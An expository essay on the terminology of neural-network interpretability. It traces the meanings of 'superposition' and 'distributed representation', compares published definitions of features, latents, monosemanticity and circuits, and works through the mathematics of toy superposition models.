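They showed that broadly tuned units can be more precise than narrowly tuned ones. Suppose a network records the position of a dot on a plane using binary units, each of which is on when the dot is inside its circular zone. The pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the boundary of a zone, so more crossings make the record more precise. A dot moving along a line crosses more boundaries if the zones are larger. For a feature that varies in *k* dimensions, the precision is proportional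 to *nr*<sup>*k*−1</sup>, where *n* is the number of units and *r* is the radius of the zones. An edge segment in three-dimensional space can vary in six dimensions, so doubling the radius makes the record 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times as precise.

Hinton and colleagues called this *coarse coding* and warned that it works only if features are sparse. If many dots are present at once, each zone contains several of them and the pattern no longer shows where they are. Elhage and colleagues found 36 years later that superposition also depends on sparsity. But in coarse coding, the dots that share a unit are neighbours, and the method is useful only if neighbours call for similar responses. In superposition, features that call for different responses, such as dogs and cars, can share a unit.

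"Interference" also appears in the 1986 chapter. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also change its response to gorillas, because the patterns for the two apes overlap. Hinton and colleagues called this effect interference if the items are unrelated and generalisation if they are similar, and they thought it was normally helpful. Patterns at right angles would prevent both. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, interference is only a drawback of fitting in more features.

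The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in his doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), that the essence of distributed representation was "semantic superposition", in which a network represents several contents over the same space. He complained that researchers claimed to find distributed representations everywhere but described them in very different ways. In a 1991 paper, quoted in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he wrote that two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, he acknowledged that it may be misguided to define distribution by how items correspond to resources.

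Van Gelder's definition doesn't depend on the number of items or units. Suppose two units can output negative numbers, and the pattern (1, 1) represents one item and (1, −1) another. Van Gelder would call the items superposed because both use both units. But the patterns are at right angles, so a later unit can read either without interference from the other. With only two features in two dimensions, this is not superposition in the 2022 sense, which requires more features than dimensions.

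The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave another definition in 1990. According to *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), he called a representation superpositional if the pattern for a conjunction is the sum of the patterns for its parts, so that Ψ(*p* and *q*) = Ψ(*p*) + Ψ(*q*). Klindt and colleagues checked this on an image network and found that its activations for a picture of an elephant with a pink ball were close to the sum of its activations for separate pictures of the elephant and the ball.

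A network can add patterns in this way and still have unused dimensions. Yet Klindt and colleagues cite van Gelder and *Toy Models of Superposition* together as support for one "superposition principle". They then explain that networks overlay features in superposition because there are more features than dimensions, so within a few pages the word refers both to adding patterns and to this shortage of dimensions.

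Some psychologists used "superposition" for a kind of failure. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) describes the "superposition catastrophe", in which a network activates the patterns for several words at once and they blend into an ambiguous one. The paper argues that some cells in the cortex are highly selective because this lets the brain keep several things active together. Superposition in this sense results from activating several items at once, whereas in the 2022 sense it is worthwhile mainly when features are seldom active together.

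Elhage and colleagues traced the word back only as far as work by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in language models. This was the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that they knew of. Arora's group suggested that the vector for a word with several senses is a superposition of vectors for the separate senses, which connects the history of "superposition" with that of "polysemanticity". The vector for "bank", for example, would be a weighted sum of a riverside vector and a financial one.

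Compressed sensing linked superposition to the question of how many features a layer can represent. It is the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of weighted sums, which is impossible in general but possible if nearly all the numbers on the long list are zero. A layer's activations can be seen as the short list and its features as the long one. In the harder problem of *sparse coding*, the weights are also unknown. Neuroscientists usually think of neurons as a sparse code for the outside world, whereas interpretability researchers looked for a sparse code underlying the neurons' activations.

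### From a car circuit to a count of dimensions

In *Zoom In*, superposition happens between two layers. The first has a clean car detector, and the weights leading to the second spread the car signal over dog detectors. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate" because the network had a clean car signal and then mixed it with other things. If it had never separated cars from dogs, polysemantic neurons might have been an unavoidable by-product of how it recognises both. *Zoom In* classifies superposition as a circuit motif, like the merging of left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and suggests that it makes room for more features.

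Two years later that suggestion had become the definition. Elhage and colleagues, again including Olah, wrote that superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions". This definition makes superposition a property of a single representation, regardless of what earlier layers do. In 2020 the term referred to the spreading of a feature over several neurons, which is now considered one of superposition's effects.

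The two meanings differ in some cases. Suppose a layer of ten neurons represents ten features in ten directions at right angles, none of which lines up with a neuron. Every feature is spread over several neurons, and the neurons are polysemantic. A reader of *Zoom In* could reasonably call this superposition, but it is not superposition under the 2022 definition, because the layer does not represent more features than it has dimensions. A word embedding is the reverse case. Elhage and colleagues do not call its axes neurons, because nothing in the network's design singles them out, and no earlier layer need have held a clean version of any feature. The embedding is still in superposition under the 2022 definition if it represents more features than it has dimensions.

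The car circuit shows a feature spread over neurons that also represent other features, but it doesn't show that the layer has more features than neurons, because nobody had counted its features. Elhage and colleagues evidently did not regard it as proof, since they knew of no unambiguous demonstration of feature superposition in a neural network before their own. They used small networks and artificial data with features they had chosen, so they knew how many there were.

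They present this history as one continuous line of thought, and it largely was. A footnote in *Zoom In* already cites the large number of directions that are almost at right angles. The new definition made the idea precise enough for mathematics and extended it beyond neurons. Its drawback is that researchers must settle what counts as a feature in a layer before they can count the features there, which they didn't have to do to trace the car signal into the dog neurons.

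According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, many researchers and grantmakers treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing, although most written explanations keep the two apart. Its author, who had worked as a grantmaker, estimated that confusing terminology had wasted hours of that work, and that muddled concepts had wasted dozens if not hundreds of hours of research. This is only one person's testimony, but it describes false agreement that wasted people's time. People proposed to solve superposition with methods from research on *disentanglement*, which tries to separate the main factors that vary in a set of data. Those methods nearly always assume fewer factors than dimensions, so they might help with the ten-feature layer, but not with a layer that has more features than dimensions.

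The meaning of "superposition" in physics may encourage the mistake. Jason Gross, an interpretability researcher quoted in the post, pointed out that a quantum state is in superposition if it is a combination of the states a physicist can observe. This doesn't require more states than dimensions. Someone who learned the word in physics would have good reason to apply it to the ten-feature layer.

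### Sixteen coloured shapes

Olah (2023) turned to the older term "distributed representation" in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note with the same main title as the 1986 chapter. The note uses an example that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe published in 1989. Thorpe described four codes in which neurons, each either on or off, represent the 16 possible combinations of four shapes and four colours.

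| Thorpe's name | Neurons | Response to a green square | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16, one for each coloured shape | The "green square" neuron is on | Neither |
| Semi-local | 8, one for each colour and each shape | The "green" and "square" neurons are on | Composition |
| Highly distributed | 4 | One of the 16 possible on-off patterns | Superposition |
| Semi-distributed | Fewer than 8 | One combination of neurons means "green" and another means "square" | Both |

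The codes seem to lie on a single scale, along which the number of neurons falls from 16 to 8 to 4 and the number a stimulus can turn on rises from one to two to as many as four. Olah argued that this scale combines two separate strategies: *composition*, which represents an object by its independent properties, and *superposition*, which represents more items than there are neurons.

The strategies differ in what a later neuron can compute from a weighted sum. With 16 neurons, it can respond to any set of stimuli, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. With the eight-neuron code, it can't pick out that set. The weights for "black" and "circle" would have to add up to more than the neuron's threshold, and so would the weights for "white" and "triangle", so all four would total more than twice the threshold. But the weights for "black" and "triangle"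 must add up to no more than the threshold, and so must the weights for "white" and "circle", so the same four can't total more than twice the threshold. Hinton and colleagues had described the same limitation in 1986, using the coordinates of dots as an example. They also described the *binding problem*: a red circle next to a blue square turns on the same four neurons as a blue circle next to a red square.

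In return, whatever a network learns about green applies to every green shape. The four-neuron code lacks this advantage, because in general no weighted sum of its neurons' activities picks out the green patterns. It also can't represent two objects at once. If 0001 stands for one coloured shape and 0010 for another, turning on both neurons gives 0011, which stands for a third. The code's strength is that its 16 items can be completely unrelated.

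A network has to trade one strategy against the other. A group of *m* on-off neurons has 2<sup>*m*</sup> states. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, so *n* can't be larger than *m*. If only one item occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 2<sup>*m*</sup> items. Four neurons can represent four features that combine freely or 16 items that never combine. Intermediate cases are possible because real features do not combine freely. Representing one coloured shape at a time uses only 16 of the eight-neuron code's 256 states, which leaves room for further features in superposition.

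Both strategies satisfy the 1986 definition of a distributed representation. In the eight-neuron code, a green square activates two units, and the "green" unit helps represent four stimuli. In the four-neuron code, most stimuli activate several units, and each unit helps represent eight stimuli. Two researchers could agree that both codes are distributed, but one would expect the network to handle new combinations well, while the other would expect it to store more items than it has neurons. As Olah observed, people sometimes credit distributed representations with both benefits, though a network gains one at the expense of the other.

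Others besides van Gelder had noticed problems with the term. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, wrote that "local" and "distributed" were both open to misinterpretation and called for a better classification. Course slides from the University of Toronto compare "distributed" to "moving", which makes sense only relative to something else. The eight-neuron code is local relative to colours and distributed relative to coloured shapes. Elhage and colleagues had already made much the same distinction as Olah in 2022, and Olah did not claim it was new. People in different fields made similar complaints over more than thirty years, which suggests that many who used the word did not notice the difference, although none of these texts documents two particular researchers misunderstanding each other.

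The term "superposition" has not fully solved the problem. The eight-neuron code is superposed in van Gelder's sense, because the "green" neuron helps to represent four different things, and LibreTexts reaches the same conclusion about representations built from shared features. For Olah, the same code is the standard example of composition without superposition. Each answer is correct by its own definition, as with the helium atom.

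Even in the simplest of the four codes, which has 16 neurons, it is unclear what counts as a feature. Olah noted that a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, could tell whether an object is red by adding up the four neurons for red shapes. He did not think that this gave the code a "red" feature, but the broad definition of a feature in *Zoom In* would allow one. If the four colours and four shapes count as features alongside the 16 coloured shapes, the layer represents 24 features in 16 dimensions. The code, which Olah describes as free of superposition, is then in superposition by the 2022 definition, with no change to its neurons or weights.

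## Published definitions compared

Whether Thorpe's 16-neuron code is in superposition depends on what counts as a feature. Researchers have published many definitions of "feature" and several each of "monosemantic" and "circuit". Some of these definitions differ only in wording. Others imply different claims about networks, and a few conflict with other passages in the same paper.

### Three working definitions in "Toy Models of Superposition"

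Elhage and colleagues found it "quite challenging" to define a feature, and offered three working definitions instead of one.

The broadest definition, given in the glossary of *Zoom In*, counts any function of the input as a feature. Elhage and colleagues objected that this leaves out what had impressed them about the features they saw, which form reliably across models and look like basic units for reasoning about the data. For example, "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" do not, though all four are functions of the input.

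A narrower definition limits features to properties of the input that people can understand. But networks may use properties nobody understands yet, which this definition would exclude. For example, AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described.

Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curves qualify because capable vision networks reliably have curve detectors. Cats and cars, which share a neuron in InceptionV1, would qualify if a larger network devoted a separate neuron to each. They called this definition "slightly circular" and wrote their paper with it in mind, but thought it important not to settle on any definition too early.

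All three definitions describe a feature in terms of the input, but they differ in what a researcher must accept to use them. The "any function" definition makes no claim about networks, so no discovery about a network could show that something is not a feature. Under "a property people can understand", whether something is a feature depends on the observer, so two people who know different amounts of chemistry can disagree about it while agreeing about everything the network does. The large-network definition is a prediction about networks that may never exist. It also closely matches the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a small network simulates a larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. A researcher who doubts the hypothesis therefore has less reason to adopt the definition.

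The other two definitions count A minus B in the three-neuron network as a feature. The large-network definition probably excludes it, because a bigger network trained to find edges would not need a neuron that computes the signed difference.

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the large-network definition as an alternative to their own, which defines features as the units of a representation that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. They deliberately don't require that humans be able to understand a feature. In one of their examples, some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which the models use for arithmetic with days. The circle needs two dimensions, but it counts as a single feature if it can't be split into independent parts. This conflicts with the start of their account of circuits,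 where they say they have defined features "as directions in activation space", because a direction has only one dimension.

Olah conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they add together and that a stronger feature is a scaled-up version of a weaker one. He kept only the claim about linear behaviour, which allows for circular features. Each point on the circle gives a direction with a fixed meaning, so counting each direction as a feature gives infinitely many features. Olah expected his new definitions to change too, and recommended a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos about how mathematicians benefit from revising their definitions.

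### Properties, patterns and latents

Since 2023 much of the work on features has used *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations by combining only a few directions at a time from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that these directions match the other network's features, and many call the directions "features".

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind objected in *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology* that "feature" could refer to an attribute of the input, such as being in English, to the pattern of activity that represents that attribute in a network, or to an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. He thought using the word for all three was sloppy at best and begged the question at worst, because calling a dictionary entry a feature assumes that the autoencoder has found something the network uses. His team kept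 "feature" for the attribute and the pattern and called the dictionary entries *latents*, as it had already done in its report on Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models.

The convention lets researchers ask separately whether a network represents numbers at all, what form the representation takes, and whether any latent captures it. In the terms set out earlier, it turns a likely false agreement into a known difference. But one word still covers both the attribute and the pattern. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the two with the philosophers' terms *content*, for what a representation is about, and *vehicle*, for the part of the system that carries it. For example, a direction that becomes active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is a vehicle, and the bridge is its content.

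New names will not remove every difference. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things researchers call features, including single neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits, and attributes the ambiguity to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". That seems right for neurons and directions, because people who call neurons features and people who call directions features expect to find meaning in different places, and they would still disagree if they used two words. It is less convincing for latents, because hardly anyone would argue that an entry in a dictionary and an attribute of a text are competing definitions of the same thing.

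Not all researchers have adopted the term "latent". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" in its "technical meaning", a unit in a sparse autoencoder, and then asks how such features relate to human concepts. This usage is consistent, and by 2026 it was a deliberate choice, but it conflicts with *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), which defines features as human-interpretable properties that a model's activations encode. A unit that responds to an uninterpretable mixture of inputs is a feature under the first definition but not the second.

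### Two, four or twenty features

A former interpretability researcher has sorted the uses of "feature" by what people are doing when they use the word. When asked for a definition, researchers tend to call features the basic variables of the algorithm the network runs. In practice, they usually mean a noticeable property of the input that the network represents, and whose representation they can manipulate to change the network's behaviour in a sensible way. In theoretical work, they often assume that features exist, as with the toy models of 2022, which were given predefined features as inputs.

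The definition people give when asked is the hardest to apply, because a network may not run any single clean algorithm. Researchers can misinterpret even a tiny network. Those who studied one trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2, first concluded from its outputs that one of its layers multiplies two numbers, *x* and *y*, but did not explain how it does so. A later hypothesis was that the layer approximates (*x* + *y*)²/4 and (*x* − *y*)²/4 and subtracts the second from the first, which gives *xy*. Later still, they found that the layer approximates an integral of trigonometric functions. Each of these accounts of the same weights implies a different list of basic variables.

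The same researcher's main example is a model that classifies pictures of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes as "bleggs", "blubes", "reggs" and "rubes". Suppose we run the model on twenty pictures and find that one layer's activations vary mainly along two directions. One runs from blue (−1) to red (+1) and the other from egg (−1) to cube (+1), so a regg is at about (1, −1) and a rube at about (1, 1). We can describe this layer in at least three ways.

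| Number of features | What they are | Active for one picture of a regg | What the description is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Redness and cubeness | Both, with values 1 and −1 | Writing the computation as a short program |
| 4 | One for each kind of object | The "regg" feature only | Testing the model case by case |
| 20 | One for each picture | The feature for that picture only | Recording what the model has memorised |

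Two features seems the obvious answer, and a programmer who wrote the weights by hand to compute colour and shape would have had those two in mind. The two-feature description also makes predictions about new objects, such as that a purple cube should land near (0, 1). The four-feature description has no place for a purple cube, but it is useful for testing. If the layer behaves alike for all reggs and differently for rubes, a tester can check each kind of object once instead of checking every possible picture, just as software testers group inputs. The twenty-feature description is the right one for facts that follow no rule. For example, a model that knows the birth dates of a thousand celebrities has probably memorised them one by one.

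A sparse autoencoder may not learn the description that the rest of the network uses. Training penalises it for errors in rebuilding the activations and for using many latents at once. The four-feature description needs only one number for each picture, while the two-feature description needs two, so an autoencoder with enough latents may learn kinds of object even when later layers use only colour and shape. With even more latents, it might devote one to each picture, which would also let it rebuild small differences such as a furry surface.

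The choice also determines whether the layer is in superposition. Its two main directions hold two features without overlap, but four or twenty features exceed the number of dimensions. Two people who agreed about every activation and weight could still disagree about whether it is in superposition. The former researcher advised saying which computation a description is meant to capture. In an update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team left open the more basic question of whether features might be "just a pragmatically useful abstraction".

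### Inputs or effects

Researchers can define a latent by the inputs that activate it or by its effect on what the model does next.

In a language model with a single layer, Anthropic's researchers found hundreds of latents for the word "the". One is active on "the" in writing about materials science, which seems a strange category when the latent is described by its inputs. The category makes more sense when the latent is described by its effect, which is to make the model more likely to continue with "magnetic", "coupling", "electron" or "scattering". Such words often follow "the" in physics papers. In deeper models, an early latent affects the output only through the layers after it, so its effect may be much harder to describe.

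Elhage and colleagues defined features by the input. Olah had argued earlier, in an essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread that compares networks to computer programs, that a variable's meaning ultimately comes from how the program's operations use it. On that view, a description of a latent's inputs gives at most half of its meaning. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests each description both on the inputs that activate a latent and on the latent's effect on the output. Its output-based methods describe a latent with words from the model's vocabulary, but there may be no such words for a latent that tracks position in a text.

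Descriptions of a latent by its inputs and by its effects often disagree. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores latents from two Gemma 2 models separately on their inputs and their outputs. Researchers *steer* a model by amplifying a latent while the model runs. Latents with high output scores steered the models well, but those with high input scores and low output scores had no meaningful influence on the text. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that in small models trained on artificial languages, most latents had no causal effect on the computation. Someone who defines features by inputs can still call these latents features, but under a definition based on effects, the autoencoder found a pattern in the activations that the network doesn't use, much as an observer of the three-neuron network can read off A minus B.

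### What "monosemantic" requires

A monosemantic unit has one meaning, so the word inherits every difficulty about what a meaning is. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, separates five criteria in current research:

- The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour.
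- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

The paper argues that a unit can meet one of these and fail another. Suppose a latent is active in 100 passages, all about brain science, but the data contain 1,000 passages about brain science. Its inputs are coherent, yet it misses 90% of the passages it is supposed to detect. Anthropic distinguishes *specificity*, the chance that the concept is present if the latent is active, from *sensitivity*, the chance that the latent is active if the concept is present. Its researchers had mostly measured specificity, which they could do by reading the passages that activate a latent. To measure sensitivity, they had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to each concept. The latents did not match their labels perfectly, and there was some evidence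 that several latents divide a broad topic between them. Similarly, a latent with a high input score and a low output score is active on coherent inputs but seems to play little or no causal role.

A short description of a unit is weaker evidence of monosemanticity than it looks. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measures "lift", which is how much better a judge predicts a unit's activity on new examples with a description than without one. If the judge scores 0.5 without the description and 0.8 with it, the lift is 0.3. The paper treats lift as relevant evidence but not as proof of monosemanticity. For example, "responds to cats, foxes and the fronts of cars" is short and might predict the cat-and-car neuron's activity very well, but nobody would call that neuron monosemantic.

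Where researchers know a network's features in advance, they can define monosemanticity with a formula instead of a description. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) switches on one feature at a time and divides a neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. A neuron that responds with 1 to one feature and 0.5 to another scores 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The paper calls a neuron monosemantic if its score is above 0.999, a threshold it describes as arbitrary. The threshold is strict, since a neuron with a response of 1 to one feature and 0.0002 to each of ten others would just miss it. The score depends only on what activates the neuron, whereas Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a neuron polysemantic only if two distinct concepts activate it strongly and interventions on it affect the behaviour associated with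 both. A neuron that responds equally to cats and cars and to nothing else, but affects only what the network does about cats, scores 0.5 on the 2022 measure and is not polysemantic under the 2026 definition.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* calls a unit monosemantic if it meets two requirements: it corresponds to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further would not improve the explanation "at the chosen level of grain". The paper treats other proposed criteria as inconclusive evidence, or as properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. The argument is persuasive up to a point, because it explains why a latent can be perfectly describable and still be the wrong unit. But the researcher has to choose the grain. A "regg" latent is monosemantic for someone testing the model one kind of object at a time, provided that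 it has the right causal role. It is not monosemantic for someone who wants the shortest program, because splitting it into "red" and "egg" improves the explanation. Two researchers could therefore apply both requirements correctly to the same latent and disagree, but they could trace the disagreement to their choice of grain.

Neither requirement involves human understanding. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith had noted that much work with sparse autoencoders assumes every dictionary element will represent something people can interpret on its own. He called this the *monosemanticity assumption*. A network's variables need not be interpretable in this way. If the clock-arithmetic network had computed (*x* + *y*)²/4 as a step towards a product, that quantity would have been a single variable with a clear causal role, but it would have meant nothing in particular about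 the input. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) also separates structure from meaning. It defines monosemanticity as consistent meaning and identifies a structural condition that a unit needs for it. A measure related to that condition correlated with monosemanticity at 0.71 across 40 combinations of data, model and autoencoder. This is a strong correlation, but some units could still score well on one and badly on the other.

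### Four things called circuits

In 2024 Bereska and Gavves still defined a circuit much as *Zoom In* had, as features and the weights that connect them. By then many researchers had moved from image classifiers to *transformers*, the networks behind current language models. Transformers have large components that are natural to treat as single parts. *Attention heads* move information between positions in a text, and *MLP layers* transform the information at each position. Researchers also began to call several other things circuits.

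| Kind of circuit | Nodes | What qualifies it | In the three-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgraph of weights | Features | Weights connect the nodes | A, B and C |
| Component circuit | Parts of the architecture, such as attention heads | The parts suffice for a behaviour on a chosen set of inputs | A and C if the left pixel is always brighter; otherwise all three |
| Causal model | Variables in a proposed algorithm | Interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts | Depends on the algorithm |
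| Attribution graph | Latents, usually in a substitute for part of the network | The nodes account for the output on one input | A and C for one picture, B and C for its mirror image |

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who look for component circuits want the smallest set of parts that can reproduce a capability. They define the capability by a set of examples, such as sentences where the model must work out who received a gift. They test components by switching them off, or by replacing their activations with activations from another input, and keep the ones that matter. The circuit they find depends on the examples. If every picture has a brighter left pixel, neuron B always outputs zero and a researcher can delete it without loss. The 2020 definition would still include B, since its weight to C is as large as A's.

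A causal model starts instead with a guess about the algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) describes *causal abstraction* as a formal way to check whether such a guess matches the real causal relationships in a model. Suppose the guess is that the three-neuron network adds the left pixel's excess brightness to the right pixel's excess brightness. To test it, we show the network pixels of 0.2 and 0.6, which make A output 0 and B output 0.4. We then replace A's output with 0.7, its output for pixels of 0.9 and 0.2. If the guess is right, C should output 0.7 + 0.4, or 1.1, and it does.

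But the guess that the network subtracts the right pixel from the left and ignores the sign also passes. This algorithm has one intermediate variable, which we can match to A and B together. If we replace both outputs with those from the other picture, C gives 0.7, as the algorithm predicts. The two algorithms divide the same three neurons into different parts, so a successful test does not show that a circuit is the only correct one.

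An attribution graph describes how a model reaches its output on a single input. The model's own neurons are usually too polysemantic for this, so researchers first train a substitute for its MLP layers, often a *cross-layer transcoder*, which approximates their computation using sparse latents like an autoencoder's. They then trace how much each active latent contributes to later ones and to the final prediction. The graph's nodes therefore belong to the substitute. If the substitute computes the right answer differently from the original model, the graph can accurately describe a computation that the original never performs. This can't happen with a circuit in the 2020 sense, because its weights are the network's own.

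Barez and colleagues give a definition that covers most of this range. They define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation whose nodes can be either components or features, and say it can serve as a description of a mechanism. Bereska and Gavves call circuits the "computational primitive" of networks, which makes them parts of the network and not descriptions of it. The difference affects what would refute a proposed circuit. If someone found a shorter account of the same behaviour, a researcher who treats circuits as primitives would have to conclude that the old circuit was wrong, while one who treats them as descriptions could keep both.

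### Conflicting definitions in recent papers

Some interpretability papers from 2024 to 2026 contradict one another, or themselves, in how they use "feature", "circuit", "superposition" and "polysemanticity".

Naseem writes that a feature may correspond to an individual neuron, which he calls "monosemantic", or to a linear combination of neurons, which he calls "polysemantic". By this definition, a feature that involves several neurons is polysemantic even if it has a single clear meaning. This includes nearly all the directions that sparse autoencoders find, yet a table in the same survey lists the discovery of "monosemantic features" among the strengths of sparse autoencoders.

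*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) defines its terms to avoid confusion. It calls interpretable properties of the input "concepts" and reserves "feature" for the model's intermediate vectors, which would make a layer's whole list of activations a feature. But it later refers to monosemantic neurons and "their related input features", using "features" for what it had called "concepts". It also explains polysemantic neurons as responding to *n* concepts in fewer than *n* dimensions, which is the usual definition of superposition.

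Barez and colleagues wrote the most careful definitions of any of these surveys, but they too don't use them consistently. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. They allow for concepts that people have no words for, but also say they use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts. When they turn to sparse autoencoders, they discuss "dead features", the usual name for latents that are never active, and warn that many extracted features may be "non-causal or illusory". Their own definition requires features to be causally relevant, so this warning makes sense only if "feature" means "latent", the shift in meaning that Smith warned about.

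Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) openly change the meaning of "monosemantic" in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. They study toy versions of models that send each input to a few of many small subnetworks, or experts. They call a neuron monosemantic if it tracks a single feature, and note that neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't overlap. They then say that, for brevity, "more monosemantic" will mean "less superposition". The earlier layer of ten neurons, with ten features at right angles, has only polysemantic neurons under their definition but is as monosemantic as a layer can be under their abbreviation. The abstract says only that models with greater network sparsity "exhibit greater monosemanticity", so someone who reads no further will probably expect neurons that are easier to read.

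Chaudhari and colleagues say that two features are in "superposition" whenever their directions are not at right angles, which also differs slightly from Elhage and colleagues' definition. Suppose a plane contains one feature in the direction (1, 0) and another in the direction (0.6, 0.8). These directions are not at right angles, so Chaudhari and colleagues would say the features are in superposition. But if the activations are (*x*, *y*), a later layer can recover the strength of the first feature exactly as *x* − 0.75*y* and that of the second as 1.25*y*. Elhage and colleagues' definition excludes cases like this, where weighted sums can separate the features perfectly. If a third feature is added to the plane, there is superposition under both definitions, though arguably still not under the formula in Barez and colleagues' survey, which requires far more features than dimensions.

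## Mathematics: what the theory of superposition assumes and shows

A third feature in a plane is useful to a network only if the network can still distinguish all three. Elhage and colleagues used their toy models to study when this is possible.

### The toy model

An input to the toy model is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. If *S* is 0.9, a feature is active on one input in ten. Elhage and colleagues thought of *x* as the activations of an imaginary larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The toy model compresses *x* into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

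h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature. Column W<sub>i</sub> is the direction that represents feature *i*, so *h* is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. To read feature *i* back, the model takes the *dot product* of *h* and W<sub>i</sub>, which multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. It then adds a constant *b*<sub>i</sub>, the *bias*, and applies *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of directions. Two directions at right angles have a dot product of zero. If the dot product isn't zero, each feature interferes with the readout of the other.

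Training adjusts W and *b* to reduce the loss, which adds up squared errors over all inputs and features:

L = Σ I<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>)²

The importance I<sub>i</sub> sets how much an error in feature *i* costs.

When a model has two dimensions for five features of differing importance, the number it represents depends on how sparse the features are. If the features are always active, the model represents the two most important ones at right angles and leaves out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Without ReLU, the model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, however sparse they are.

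Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, with two features in one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and each is active with probability *p*, independently of the other. A model that stores only the first feature makes an error of 1 whenever the second is active, so its average squared error is *p*. A model can instead store the difference, *h* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, and read the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). This fails only when both features are active, because *h* is then 0 and the model reads both as 0. The average squared error is 2*p*², which for *p* = 0.05 is 0.005 instead of 0.05.

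A readout without ReLU explains only half of the variation in each feature, at any sparsity. With ReLU and *p* = 0.05, it explains about 95%. Someone who tests this layer with a linear probe might therefore conclude that it barely represents either feature, even though a readout with ReLU would recover both.

Larger toy models work similarly. As sparsity rises, most inputs with any active features have exactly one. On those inputs, ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias can cancel small positive interference.

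### The pentagon, and where it fails

Suppose five directions of length 1 point to the corners of a regular pentagon, at angles of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. The dot product of neighbouring directions is cos 72°, or 0.31, and that of any other pair is cos 144°, or −0.81. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are 0, the raw readouts are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying ReLU leaves only feature 1.

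| Active features, each with value 1 | Raw readouts of features 1 to 5 | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2, which are neighbours | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3, which are not | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The bias also reduces the readout of feature 1 from 1 to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models compensate by making the directions longer. A length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.45 bring the readout back to 1. But the bias subtracts the same amount from weak features as from strong ones, so a value of 0.5 reads as 0.28, and values below 0.31 read as 0.

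The last row of the table shows a worse failure. Features 1 and 3 are active, but the model recovers neither and instead outputs feature 2, which is absent. A better decoder wouldn't help, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to the same point that feature 2 produces with a value of 0.62. How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If the five features are independent and 90% sparse, about 8% of inputs have two or more active features, compared with about 0.1% at 99% sparsity.

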